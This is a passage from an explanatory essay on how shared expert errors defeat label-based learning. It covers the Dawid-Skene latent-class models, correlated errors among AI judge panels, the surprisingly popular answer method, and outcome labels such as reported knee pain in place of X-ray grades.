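Not knowing the prevalence matters mainly when the best decision depends on it, as it does in a small example that Li and Cai construct. The example has a **student**, the model being trained, and two **weak supervisors**, less capable sources that provide its training labels. Each case has three features, u, z and v, each set to +1 or −1 by an independent coin toss. Supervisor 1 labels a case 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 labels it −2u + z − v. The student can use only u and z. The truth is u/2 + v in world A and −u/2 − v in world B, but the cases and labels are the same in both.

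| Mean squared error | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Training a student on supervisor 1 makes the predictions worse in world A and better in world B. Without verified cases, a developer who must say which world applies will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds.

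The developer could also train the student on a blend of the two sets of labels. If supervisor 1 has weight t in the blend, the student learns (4t − 2)u + z, and its error is

2 + (4t − 2.5)² in world A, and 2 + (4t − 1.5)² in world B

The best weight for supervisor 1 is therefore 5/8 in world A and 3/8 in world B. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both worlds, and no other rule can guarantee less. That error is only modestly above the minimum of 2, so hedging works tolerably well for the blend, but it doesn't help answer the yes-or-no question about supervisor 1.

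In each world, one supervisor gives labels that tend to fall as the truth rises, which may seem unlike a real expert. Adding 3z to the truth in both worlds makes both supervisors' labels rise with the truth and leaves the best weights at 5/8 and 3/8. The student still does worse than supervisor 1 in world A and better in world B, by the same amounts. The theory covers only linear students and squared error, but one counterexample is enough to show that labels need not determine the best decision.

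### Aims and biases

The same problem arises when a program tries to learn what people want by watching what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward function can produce any behaviour given a suitable planner. Even a complete record of what the person would do in every situation therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

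Their example is a hand of poker. Alice holds a strong hand that loses only if Bob has two particular cards, and she calls. She may want to win the money and have worked out that Bob probably lacks those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he holds them. The call makes sense in either case, even though the two aims are opposites.

Judgment labels have the same ambiguity. A cardiologist who writes "non-STEMI" for a patient with a blocked artery may have been looking for a blockage and missed it, or may have correctly applied the millimetre criteria. If a model is meant to do what the expert was trying to do, its correct output for this patient depends on which task that was.

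Economists have long faced a version of this problem when inferring people's preferences and beliefs from their choices. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey methods for doing so in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They note that a trivial formula, which assigns high value to whatever people often choose, can always fit the choices perfectly. The formula is generally wrong, and the error shows when conditions change and people no longer behave as it predicts.

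The survey also describes the assumptions researchers add to get an answer. In one study, researchers recovered professional tennis players' beliefs about where to serve, because they could safely assume that the players wanted to win. Two sufficiently different environments can also reveal a person's preferences, provided that the person acts nearly optimally in both. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that condition and find that no number of environments is enough. Economists often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. For a profession with a blind spot, this would rule out the shared error by assumption.

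### Whether simplicity can break the tie

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann test this by measuring the simplicity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour then do very well:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
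- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite, and fails at every step.

Each of these explanations is only a few lines longer than a description of the behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because any explanation must reproduce the behaviour. Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible explanation from one that reverses both the planner's effect and all the person's aims, because adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program.

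These results are proved for any reasonable programming language. The further claim that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by arguing that a sensible explanation must specify the size of each bias in each situation, that people disagree about what counts as a bias, and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating biases from aims. These arguments show that the sensible explanation is long, but not that a shorter program could produce the same behaviour. If people really do act on aims that their biases distort, the shortest program that produces their behaviour might well compute both the aims and the biases. The conjecture therefore remains open, but the mirror image is a problem whether or not the conjecture is true.

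When the only data are expert labels, a preference for simpler explanations favours the view that the experts are right, even when they share an error. That view needs only one rule, whereas a shared error needs two, one for the truth and one for how the labels depart from it. In the example of the thousand patients, the preference therefore favours the column in which the 96 are healthy. Data beyond the labels can change which explanation is simpler. If patients whom doctors called healthy keep dying of heart attacks, each death has to be explained separately if the doctors were right, and a missed blockage becomes the simpler explanation.

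### Unidentified does not mean unguessable

People often guess correctly where others have made mistakes. A cardiologist from another hospital who read the thousand patients' files might say at once that the atypical group looks ill. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely judge one another's aims and biases and tend to agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour.

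So the objection is correct, but it raises the question of where the guess comes from. By Bayes' rule, labels change the odds between two explanations only to the extent that one explanation predicts them better than the other. A manager who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the experts are wrong about atypical patients should still think so after reading a million more labels of the same kind, because both explanations predict those labels equally well. If the 30 percent rests on sound medical knowledge, it is worth acting on. But the manager can't tell from the labels whether it does, and a manager with a badly mistaken opinion would find no reason in them to change it.

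Even a guess too vague to act on can be useful. Li and Cai show that an upper limit on the size of the relevant part of the shared error is enough to place the gain from training a student within a known interval. If that interval excludes zero, the decision whether to train the student can be made safely without any verified cases. The limit is again outside information, but it is much easier to supply than the error itself.

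### What can break the tie

Each remedy either restricts the errors that experts can make or brings in data other than their labels.

The easiest assumption to add is **conditional independence**, which means that once the truth about a case is fixed, knowing one expert's error doesn't help predict another's. Any agreement beyond chance must then come from the truth. Chen and colleagues note that statisticians have used this assumption since 1979 to estimate raters' error rates without verified answers. They reject it for language models, which share training data and methods, and it is doubtful for doctors who share textbooks for the same reason. The assumption is most harmful when experts share a blind spot, because five identical mistakes then count as strong evidence that the experts are right. Even when a suitable form of the assumption holds, it may not determine everything. For numerical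 labels from at least three supervisors, Li and Cai find that their version determines everything needed to choose the best blend except one number, the overall scale.

Outcome labels replace the experts' opinions with recorded outcomes. Using them assumes that those outcomes are close to the target and that the records cover the experts' blind spot. The second assumption often fails because experts decide who gets tested. If doctors send only patients with ST elevation for an immediate angiogram, the angiograms provide little information about the patients the doctors overlooked.

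Using verified cases requires the weakest assumptions about the experts' errors, which can take any form. But the sample must include cases the experts get wrong, and the number of cases needed depends largely on how rare those are. For example, a random sample of 100 patients has more than a one in three chance of missing a group that makes up 1 percent of patients.

Knowing how experts err can substitute for knowing the truth directly. In one example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 flagged 56.2 percent of 1,000 texts as toxic. A comparison with reference answers indicated that it catches at least 75.5 percent of toxic texts, so the toxic share can be at most 56.2/75.5, or 74.4 percent. A similar limit on its false alarms gives a minimum of 46.8 percent. The share according to the reference answers was 65.0 percent. This method assumes that error rates measured on one set of cases also hold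 on the next. The reference answers were themselves experts' judgments, so any error those experts shared would have affected the limits.

Error rates that change over time can also help. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person acts badly at first and improves with practice. The paper proves that an observer can then infer the person's aims in some settings, but that no guarantee is possible in others. The assumption is doubtful for a blind spot, since doctors who never hear about the blockages they missed cannot learn from them.

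The last source is the learner's prior knowledge. A model trained on many texts about hearts, arteries and causes of death may have evidence that a group of labels is wrong, much as the visiting cardiologist did. Relying on this knowledge assumes that it is correct and did not come mainly from the profession whose labels are in doubt. It also assumes that the model's answers will reflect this knowledge. But when the experts are right, training on their judgments rewards predicting what they would say as much as giving the true answer, and when they share an error, it rewards only the prediction.

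## Inferring the truth from several experts

The least demanding remedy requires only the experts' labels and an assumption about how their errors are related. A **latent-truth model** infers the unobserved truth about each case from several experts' labels, giving more weight to the experts who seem more reliable. It estimates reliability only from agreement among the experts, so shared errors bias its estimates.

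### The Dawid-Skene model

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the best-known model of this kind, which was developed for conflicting entries in patients' records. It describes each expert with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the expert gives each possible label for each true answer. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the whole table can be described by sensitivity (the share of ill patients the expert calls ill) and specificity (the share of healthy patients the expert calls healthy). The model assumes that these rates are the same for every kind of patient and that the experts' errors are independent given the true answer.

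Anyone who knew the true diagnoses could count each expert's errors, and anyone who knew the error rates could use Bayes' rule to estimate the diagnoses. The algorithm knows neither, so it starts from a guess, usually the majority vote, and alternates between two steps:

1. Treat the current guess as the truth, and calculate each expert's confusion matrix and the share of patients who are ill.
2. Use these figures to recalculate each patient's probability of being ill.

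Suppose doctors A, B and C each diagnose the same 200 patients. This table shows how often one of them disagrees with the other two.

| Who disagreed | Majority says "ill" | Majority says "healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61 | 61 |
| A | 7 | 7 |
| B | 16 | 16 |
| C | 16 | 16 |

If the majority is right, A is correct for 93 percent of the patients in each column, and B and C for 84 percent. Now take a patient whom B and C call ill and A calls healthy. Either A has made a mistake, or B and C both have. Half of all patients are ill, so the two possibilities have these weights:

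ill: 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.0247

healthy: 0.5 × 0.93 × 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0119

The chance of illness is 0.0247 divided by the sum, or 67 percent. In the next pass, this patient counts as 0.67 of an ill patient and 0.33 of a healthy one. The estimated accuracy of B and C drops to 82 percent, and the patient's chance of illness drops to 60 percent. The chance falls below one half on the eighth pass and eventually settles at 46 percent, with estimated accuracies of 95 percent for A and 80 percent for B and C.

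The algorithm ends up giving A's diagnosis rather than the majority's. This is correct, because the votes in the table are exactly those that independent doctors with those accuracies would produce. The method, which Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure", has found the doctors' error rates without using any true diagnoses.

### Training a classifier at the same time

Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, extended the model to train a classifier along the way. They worked on programs that help radiologists find cancer, where establishing the truth takes a biopsy. In the Dawid-Skene model, every patient starts with the same probability of illness, the overall share of ill patients. Raykar and colleagues replace it with p, the classifier's prediction from that patient's record. Let L₁ be the probability that the experts would give their actual labels if the patient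 were ill, and L₀ the same probability if the patient were healthy. The updated chance of illness is

μ = pL₁ / (pL₁ + (1 − p)L₀)

Each pass re-estimates the experts' error rates and trains the classifier on the current values of μ, each patient's estimated probability of being ill. It then recalculates μ. A patient with μ = 0.8 counts in training as 0.8 of an ill patient and 0.2 of a healthy one with the same record.

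Taking logarithms turns the formula into a weighted vote. An expert's weight is the log-odds of their sensitivity plus the log-odds of their specificity. In the example above, A's final weight is 5.9 and B and C have 2.8 each, so A narrowly outvotes them combined.

In Raykar and colleagues' experiments, this joint method produced better classifiers than first estimating the labels and then training on them. It can use the record to correct the experts' votes, and the votes to correct the classifier. But Raykar and colleagues admit that neither of the model's assumptions is quite true of radiologists. Some radiologists are better at certain kinds of lesion, and almost all recognise advanced cancer, so their labels are correlated.

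### Error rates from agreement among three raters

For three raters, *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) derives formulas that show how the model estimates the raters' accuracy from their agreement, so no algorithm is needed.

Let c(AB) be the share of patients whom both A and B call ill, minus the share expected if their diagnoses were unrelated. A and B both call 77 of the 200 patients ill, or 38.5 percent. Each calls half the patients ill, so if their diagnoses were unrelated, they would agree that a patient is ill in 25 percent of cases. c(AB) is therefore 0.385 - 0.25 = 0.135. Likewise, c(AC) is 0.135 and c(BC) is 0.09.

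Let d be a doctor's sensitivity minus their false-alarm rate, and θ the share of patients who are ill. If errors are conditionally independent, all agreement beyond chance comes from the truth, and

c(AB) = θ(1 − θ) × d(A) × d(B)

The same holds for the other pairs. Multiplying the two equations that involve A and dividing by the third leaves only A's skill:

c(AB) × c(AC) / c(BC) = θ(1 − θ) × d(A)²

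The left side is 0.2025 and θ is one half, so d(A) is 0.9, which matches a sensitivity of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Taking the positive root assumes the doctors do better than chance. In general θ is also unknown, and the model obtains it by comparing how often all three raters agree with how often pairs do.

Strong agreement therefore always raises the raters' estimated accuracy, even when they agree because they share a mistake. With three raters, the shares of the eight possible vote patterns add up to one, which leaves seven free numbers. The model has exactly seven unknowns, so the data can't also be used to test its assumption that the raters err independently.

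Pepe and Janes had 666 results from each of three hearing tests and knew the true hearing status behind each result. The model estimated that 54 percent of people had impaired hearing, but the true figure was 42 percent. For the second test, the formulas imply a sensitivity of about 0.76 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.13, but the true figures were 0.63 and 0.36. Under the model, anyone with two or more positive tests had at least a 78 percent chance of impairment. But diagnosing everyone in that group would have missed 30 percent of the people with impaired hearing and given a false alarm for 42 percent of the others.

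### The thousand patients again

In the hospital with a thousand patients, five equally skilled experts make independent errors on the 800 ordinary patients, but all miss the same 96 of the 120 atypical patients who are ill. Fitting the Dawid-Skene model to their labels gives the following results.

| | Model's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 226 | 320 |
| Each expert's sensitivity | 0.91 | 0.64 |
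| Each expert's specificity | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Chance of illness if all five say "healthy" | about 3 in a million | 18% |

The atypical patients mislead the model. The experts agree on all 200 of them, so the model treats these diagnoses as practically certain. It then learns the experts' error rates almost entirely from the ordinary patients, among whom each expert catches 90 percent of the ill. At that rate, all five would very rarely miss the same patient by chance, so each additional expert who misses an illness makes its estimated probability about ten times smaller.

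If the 96 patients were healthy, an expert's sensitivity would be 0.91 and specificity 0.92, which is close to the estimates. As the previous section showed, the labels alone can't determine whether these patients are healthy, and assuming conditional independence leads to the wrong conclusion that they are.

Adding a classifier, as Raykar and colleagues do, makes the estimates slightly worse. The classifier learns from the records that the experts call only 12 percent of atypical patients ill, and it lowers the starting probability of illness for those patients accordingly. The estimated chance of illness for each of the 96 falls to about one in a million, although 55 percent of the atypical patients whom all five experts call healthy are ill.

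The harm is in the model's reported confidence. The labels don't change, because with equally skilled experts the model's best guess is the same as the majority vote. A hospital that used that confidence to choose cases for a second look would put the 96 at the bottom of the list.

### Models that fit equally well

With more raters, statisticians can drop the assumption of conditional independence and model how errors depend on one another. One common model gives each patient a degree of difficulty that affects every test. Another assumes a separate group of patients on whom the tests behave differently. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, found that choosing the wrong form of dependence biases the estimates of test accuracy and of how common the disease is. With few tests, the models can fit the data about equally well and still give different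 estimates. A later review of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, *Latent Class Analysis*, reports that even ten tests are typically too few to tell the two models apart.

Checking the fit of a single model is not much safer. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016), in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, simulated diagnostic studies with dependent errors. At the usual sample sizes, standard tests of fit often failed to detect dependence large enough to matter.

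The example of the thousand patients shows how this can happen. The table compares how many patients received each number of "ill" votes with how many the fitted Dawid-Skene model predicts.

| "Ill" votes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual patients | 530 | 197 | 45 | 19 | 66 | 142 |
| Model's prediction | 521 | 215 | 37 | 17 | 71 | 140 |

The chi-square statistic, which adds up the squared differences relative to the predictions, is 4.3. This is below the 6.0 needed to reject the model at the usual 5 percent level, so the model passes even though its estimate of sensitivity is wrong by 27 percentage points. With ten thousand patients in the same proportions, the statistic would be 43 and the model would fail. That would show that the errors are dependent in some way, but not whether the 96 are ill.

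*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), the published version of Pepe and Janes's paper, concludes that any assumption about dependence must be justified from outside the data, such as by knowledge of how the disease produces the test results. Latent-truth models can still be worth using. In the simulations of *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence biased the results, but they were still much better than those from treating one imperfect test as the truth.

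### Nine AI judges, two votes

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers, and often combine several graders, hoping their mistakes will cancel out. These panels are useful for measuring shared errors because the same graders can label thousands of items cheaply.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority answer served as the truth. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

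n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Here n is the number of judges and r is their average correlation. The nine judges would count as nine independent judges if r were 0, and as one if r were 1. At this level of correlation, any number of judges would count as no more than about 2.6 independent ones.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.02 percent if errors were independent. The majority vote was right on 72 percent of items, while a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94 percent.

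More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed little of this gap. On these items the Dawid-Skene model scored 70.7 percent, slightly below a majority vote. Across four data sets, neither Dawid-Skene nor a vote weighted by each judge's known accuracy closed more than 11 percent of the gap. A third method, which set the weights using the correlations, closed 21 percent on one data set but did worse than a majority vote on another.

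But the 11 percent limit applies only to methods that combine votes. On three of the four data sets, the best single judge closed between a third and almost half of the gap. Finding that judge requires knowing the correct answers to some items, as does weighting votes by accuracy. Correct answers therefore seem more useful for choosing a judge than for weighting a panel.

This experiment treats the majority answer among people as the truth, which is also open to question. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and for those the majority answer may be only the more popular of two reasonable ones. But judges still shared errors on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, and on those items the panel was worth 2.67 independent votes. Kohli estimates that panels of people contain about twice as many independent votes as panels of models, but this comparison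 favours people because their own majority defines the truth.

More capable judges don't solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers, one of them known to be better. Each judge was right on 91 to 93 percent of the pairs, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the same formula, the three were worth 1.4 independent votes. The researchers also made ten judges by giving each of five smaller open models two different prompts. These judges were much less accurate, but together they were worth about 3.5 votes. The correlation among the leading models' errors hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for how hard each pair was for the smaller models, so it does not simply reflect pairs that every model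 finds difficult.

Independent experts help only if they are also accurate. A mixed panel of eleven large and small models was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right on 91.5 percent of the pairs, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models alone.

### Modelling the shared error

A natural response to dependence among judges is to count those who tend to agree as fewer votes. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, tested this on 13 AI agents that answered multiple-choice exam questions. Six were variants of one weak model and were right less than half the time. Four were variants of a stronger model and were right on 76 to 83 percent of the questions.

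The Dawid-Skene model wrongly ranked the six weak agents, the larger group, as the most reliable. Its answers were right on 50 percent of questions, compared with 62 percent for a majority vote. The same program beat the majority vote on simulated agents that erred independently, so the dependence between the agents' errors caused the poor result. Accuracy rose to 72 percent when Berti-Equille gave each family of agents about one vote in total.

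Discounting families worked here because the largest family happened to be the weakest. Berti-Equille also tried hundreds of smaller panels drawn from the same agents. On the exam questions, discounting beat a majority vote in 98 percent of the random panels whose largest family was not the best, but lost in 84 percent of those whose largest family was the best. Neither of two statistics calculated from the answers alone reliably distinguished these cases. Twenty questions with known answers were more useful than any of the methods, because they were enough to pick out one good agent, which was right on about 80 percent of the remaining questions.

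A hospital that gave less weight to the opinions of doctors who trained together would face the same uncertainty. Those doctors may agree because they learned the same mistake, or because they learned the right method and others didn't.

CARE, a method that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025, tries to split the agreement among AI judges into a part that comes from the quality of the answers and a part that comes from other influences the judges share. They report that it reduces error by up to 25 percent. In Berti-Equille's test, CARE scored 58 percent on the exam questions, four points below a majority vote, but it scored about three points above a majority vote on questions about popular misconceptions. These results are not strong evidence against CARE, because Berti-Equille had to convert each question into several yes-or-no items and slightly modify the method to cope with agents that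 gave identical answers. Kohli expects CARE to help little in general, because the most strongly correlated judges come from different companies and no obvious grouping explains their errors. Even if two common influences are clear from the votes, identifying which one is the truth requires information other than the votes, however refined the statistics are.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, describe a system that checks one label at a time and tracks the joint probability that the label is right and that a shared bias is present. After each opinion, the system can accept the label, ask for another opinion, obtain a fresh label, or send the case to an arbiter.

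Suppose a label has an 80 percent chance of being right, a 5 percent chance of being wrong because of a bias that the reviewers share, and a 15 percent chance of being wrong for some other reason. Reviewers approve 90 percent of right labels, 90 percent of biased ones and 20 percent of the other wrong ones. Ten approvals in a row practically rule out the other errors and raise the chance that the label is right to 94 percent. Further approvals won't raise it, because reviewers approve right and biased labels equally often. A system that treated the ten approvals as independent would put the chance at 99.996 percent.

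Yang and colleagues prove that the independent calculation can give a wrong label a probability arbitrarily close to 1, and they work out when a fresh label can help but further approvals cannot. The practical gains so far are small. In simulations where bias made repeated reviews unreliable, tracking the two probabilities jointly cut the total cost of errors and checks by an average of 4.65 percent compared with tracking them separately. More importantly, the method's guarantees assume that the developers already know how common each bias is and how it affects reviewers. In the invented example, the system avoids overconfidence because it is given the 5 percent figure, which it could not have learned from the approvals.

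### Letting experts discuss their disagreements

All these methods take the experts' labels as given. Another approach is to get more information from the experts, for instance by having them talk to each other.

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied this for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs separately, then discussed each one they had disagreed on until all three accepted the same grade. Of the cases that these final grades classed as moderate or worse, each specialist alone had found between 74 and 82 percent. A majority vote found 88 percent, and the other 12 percent were identified only through discussion.

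Discussion helped in ways that voting can't. Some specialists had mistaken dust on the lens for signs of disease, and once one of them recognised the pattern, the others could correct the mistake in many images. They also discovered that they had been applying different rules. For swelling near the centre of the retina, some had counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre, while the protocol specified one. The specialists said afterwards they had worked more precisely than doctors do in everyday practice.

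However, these percentages treat the final grade as the truth, so a photograph whose damage all three specialists overlooked counted as healthy and raised everyone's measured accuracy. Repeating the procedure doesn't solve this problem. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, other panels discussed cases online and agreed almost perfectly with an earlier panel, scoring between 0.92 and 0.96 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. This shows that the procedure is consistent, but a different measurement, such as the three-dimensional scans that Krause and colleagues recommend for diagnosing swelling, would better test whether it is correct.

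In the hospital with a thousand patients, the five experts would discuss about 328 patients, all of them ordinary. If every discussion ended with the right diagnosis, accuracy would rise from the 89.7 percent of a majority vote to 90.4 percent. The other 96 patients would still be misdiagnosed, because the experts would not discuss them.

### Asking experts to predict their colleagues

Experts also know something about how other experts will answer. A doctor who recognises an unusual presentation often knows that most colleagues would miss it. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use this knowledge in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give it, then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

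Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who say no mostly know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect to be outnumbered. Yes gets a majority of the votes, but a smaller one than predicted, so the surprisingly popular answer is no.

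To see why this works, suppose 90 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60 percent if it were not. People know these figures but don't know which case they are in. Someone who thinks there is a two-thirds chance that Philadelphia is the capital will predict

⅔ × 90 + ⅓ × 60 = 80 percent

Anyone who is at all unsure whether Philadelphia is the capital will predict that between 60 and 90 percent of people vote yes. If it is not the capital, the actual share is 60 percent, which is lower than predicted. If it is, the share is 90 percent, which is higher than predicted. Prelec and colleagues prove that the true answer to a yes-or-no question gets more votes than predicted whenever the vote is not unanimous. This is because an answer attracts more votes when it is true than when it is false, and predictions average over the two cases. The researchers also prove that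 without these predictions, votes and stated confidence are not enough to identify the true answer, even from an unlimited number of perfect reasoners.

In one experiment, art professionals estimated the prices of 90 modern works from pictures. Most works are cheap, so everyone leaned towards a low price, and a majority vote counted that shared assumption once for each voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of placing it above $30,000, while a majority vote had only a 10 percent chance of doing so. The new rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from half to about a quarter, which removed the bias.

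Another experiment tested 25 dermatologists with an average of about ten years of experience. Each judged 60 photographs of skin lesions, from a set of 80, as benign or malignant and predicted how colleagues' answers would split. Biopsies had established the truth. After correcting for chance agreement, the surprisingly popular answers matched the biopsies better than a majority vote or either of two methods based on confidence. Eighty lesions are too few to estimate the size of the advantage well. In the researchers' simulations, a study with 50 questions and 30 people would detect the rule's superiority only 40 percent of the time. Over all 490 questions in their experiments, the rule made 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote, with much larger gains on state capitals than on general knowledge. The lesions also can't show how the rule performs when all the experts share a blind spot,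 because some doctor had thought each lesion worth a biopsy.

The rule can never overturn a unanimous vote, since an answer that everyone gives can't be less popular than predicted. For the 96 patients whom all five experts call healthy, it returns "healthy". To correct a majority's error, the rule needs a minority who see what the others miss. Suppose 100 cardiologists read an ECG from a patient with a blocked artery but no ST elevation. Fifteen know the subtler signs, say "blocked", and expect 10 percent of their colleagues to do the same. The other 85 say "open" and expect 2 percent to say "blocked". The average prediction for "blocked" is 3.2 percent, but 15 percent vote for it, so the rule returns "blocked".

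The method would also side with the fifteen cardiologists if they were wrong. If they believed in a false theory and knew that few colleagues shared it, they could produce exactly the same votes and predictions. The proof excludes this case by assuming that everyone reasons correctly from the same background knowledge. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the answer that best fits misleading evidence may be false. A hospital would need to examine the arteries to find out whether the minority is right.

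## Training on outcomes instead of judgments

A hospital that examines the arteries can also use the findings as outcome labels to train its model. This keeps the experts' shared errors out of the training data if three conditions hold:

1. The outcome tracks the target. It may contain mistakes, as long as they don't cluster in the experts' blind spot.
2. The hospital records the outcome whatever the expert thought of the case.
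3. The model's inputs contain the signal that the experts miss.

### Why a less accurate label can teach more

Suppose the hospital with a thousand patients gives all of them a cheap blood test. The test misses 20 percent of ill patients and raises a false alarm for 15 percent of healthy ones, and these rates are the same for ordinary and atypical patients. On average it is wrong about 166 patients, whereas the majority vote of the five experts is wrong about only 103. The test results are still the better training labels. Among the atypical patients, 60 percent of whom are ill, the share who test positive is

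0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 54 percent

so a model trained on the results calls them ill. It also classifies every ordinary patient correctly, because 80 percent of the ill ones test positive but only 15 percent of the healthy ones. Its accuracy is 92.0 percent, the same as after training on the truth, compared with 88.0 percent for a model trained on the majority vote.

The earlier formula for the share of patients whom experts call ill applies to test results too. If the test's miss rate and false-alarm rate are the same for every kind of patient and add up to less than 1, the share who test positive rises with the true probability of illness. The model then ranks patients correctly, but its probabilities are off, so the cut-off may need to move. If the test missed 30 percent of ill patients, only 48 percent of the atypical group would test positive, and the hospital would have to set the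 cut-off slightly below one half.

The advantage disappears if doctors order the test only for patients they already consider ill and the hospital counts everyone else as healthy. At most 12 percent of the atypical patients would then be labeled ill, as with the experts' own labels. Even correct labels can't make up for information missing from the model's inputs. If the records did not distinguish atypical patients from healthy ordinary ones, the two would form a single group of 800 people, of whom 120, or 15 percent, were ill. A model trained on the true outcomes would still classify them all as healthy.

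### Reported pain instead of the X-ray grade

A study of knee pain by Pierson and colleagues (2021) came close to meeting all three conditions. Radiologists rate knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the scale based on white British patients. Black Americans report more knee pain than white Americans with the same grade, and earlier studies had pointed to causes outside the knee, such as stress. Pierson and colleagues tested whether the grade instead leaves out a source of pain inside the knee.

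The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a publicly funded study of Americans aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Participants had both knees X-rayed at regular visits and answered questions about pain in each one. This gave 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, where an observation is one knee at one visit. Because everyone answered the questions about pain, the label did not depend on whether a radiologist had seen anything wrong.

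The researchers trained a neural network to predict the pain score, which runs from 0 for the worst pain to 100 for none, from the X-ray alone. They used 2,877 of the patients for this and set aside the other 1,295 for the final test. To steer the network towards medically meaningful patterns, they also trained it to predict the radiologists' grade and their readings of 18 other features, such as bone spurs, as a secondary task.

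Black patients' scores averaged 10.6 points worse than those of other patients, nearly all of whom were white. To see how much of this gap a severity measure explains, the researchers estimated the gap that remained between patients with the same severity.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Gap at the same grade | Gap at the same network prediction | Explained by grade | Explained by network |
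|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and non-Black | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The estimates for race are fairly uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 3 to 16 percent for the grade and 33 to 56 percent for the network, but the intervals are far apart. The network also explained more of the racial gap than radiologists did when they had a better image. In the roughly one-fifth of observations that included an MRI scan, the radiologists' MRI readings explained 2 percent of the gap, while the network explained 52 percent from the X-ray.

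### Whether the network learned about knees or about patients

A network could explain much of the gap without detecting any knee damage, by recognising each patient's race from the image and predicting more pain for Black patients. *Reading Race* (2021) found that AI can recognise race in medical images.

Pierson and colleagues checked for this in two ways. For each extra point of pain the network predicted, patients reported 0.94 more points, and this fell only to 0.83 after adjusting for race, income and education. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial, income and educational group, so it had learned something besides group membership. However, a score that mixed real damage with race would pass both checks, so they don't show how much of the 43 percent comes from the knee.

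In a more informative experiment, the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data and compared the resulting network with others trained on equally large sets that included them. The network trained without Black patients explained about a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. The others explained 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. The first network could not have learned from its training data that Black patients report more pain, so recognising race is a poor explanation for the fifth it explained. Changing the label therefore seems to have helped even without a more diverse set of patients. Pierson and colleagues attribute the further improvement to diversity, presumably because some painful features are more common among Black patients, but recognising race could also have contributed.

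X-rays can also reveal which hospital took them. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients and their outcomes differed considerably between clinical centres, so a model might predict outcomes partly by recognising the centre. To test for this, Pierson and colleagues trained the network on four of their five sites and tested it on the fifth, where recognising the site would not help. Averaged over the five choices of test site, the network still explained 31 percent of the racial gap, compared with 7 percent for the grade. They also covered parts of each image to see which ones changed the prediction. In the example they show, the parts that changed it were in and around the joint.

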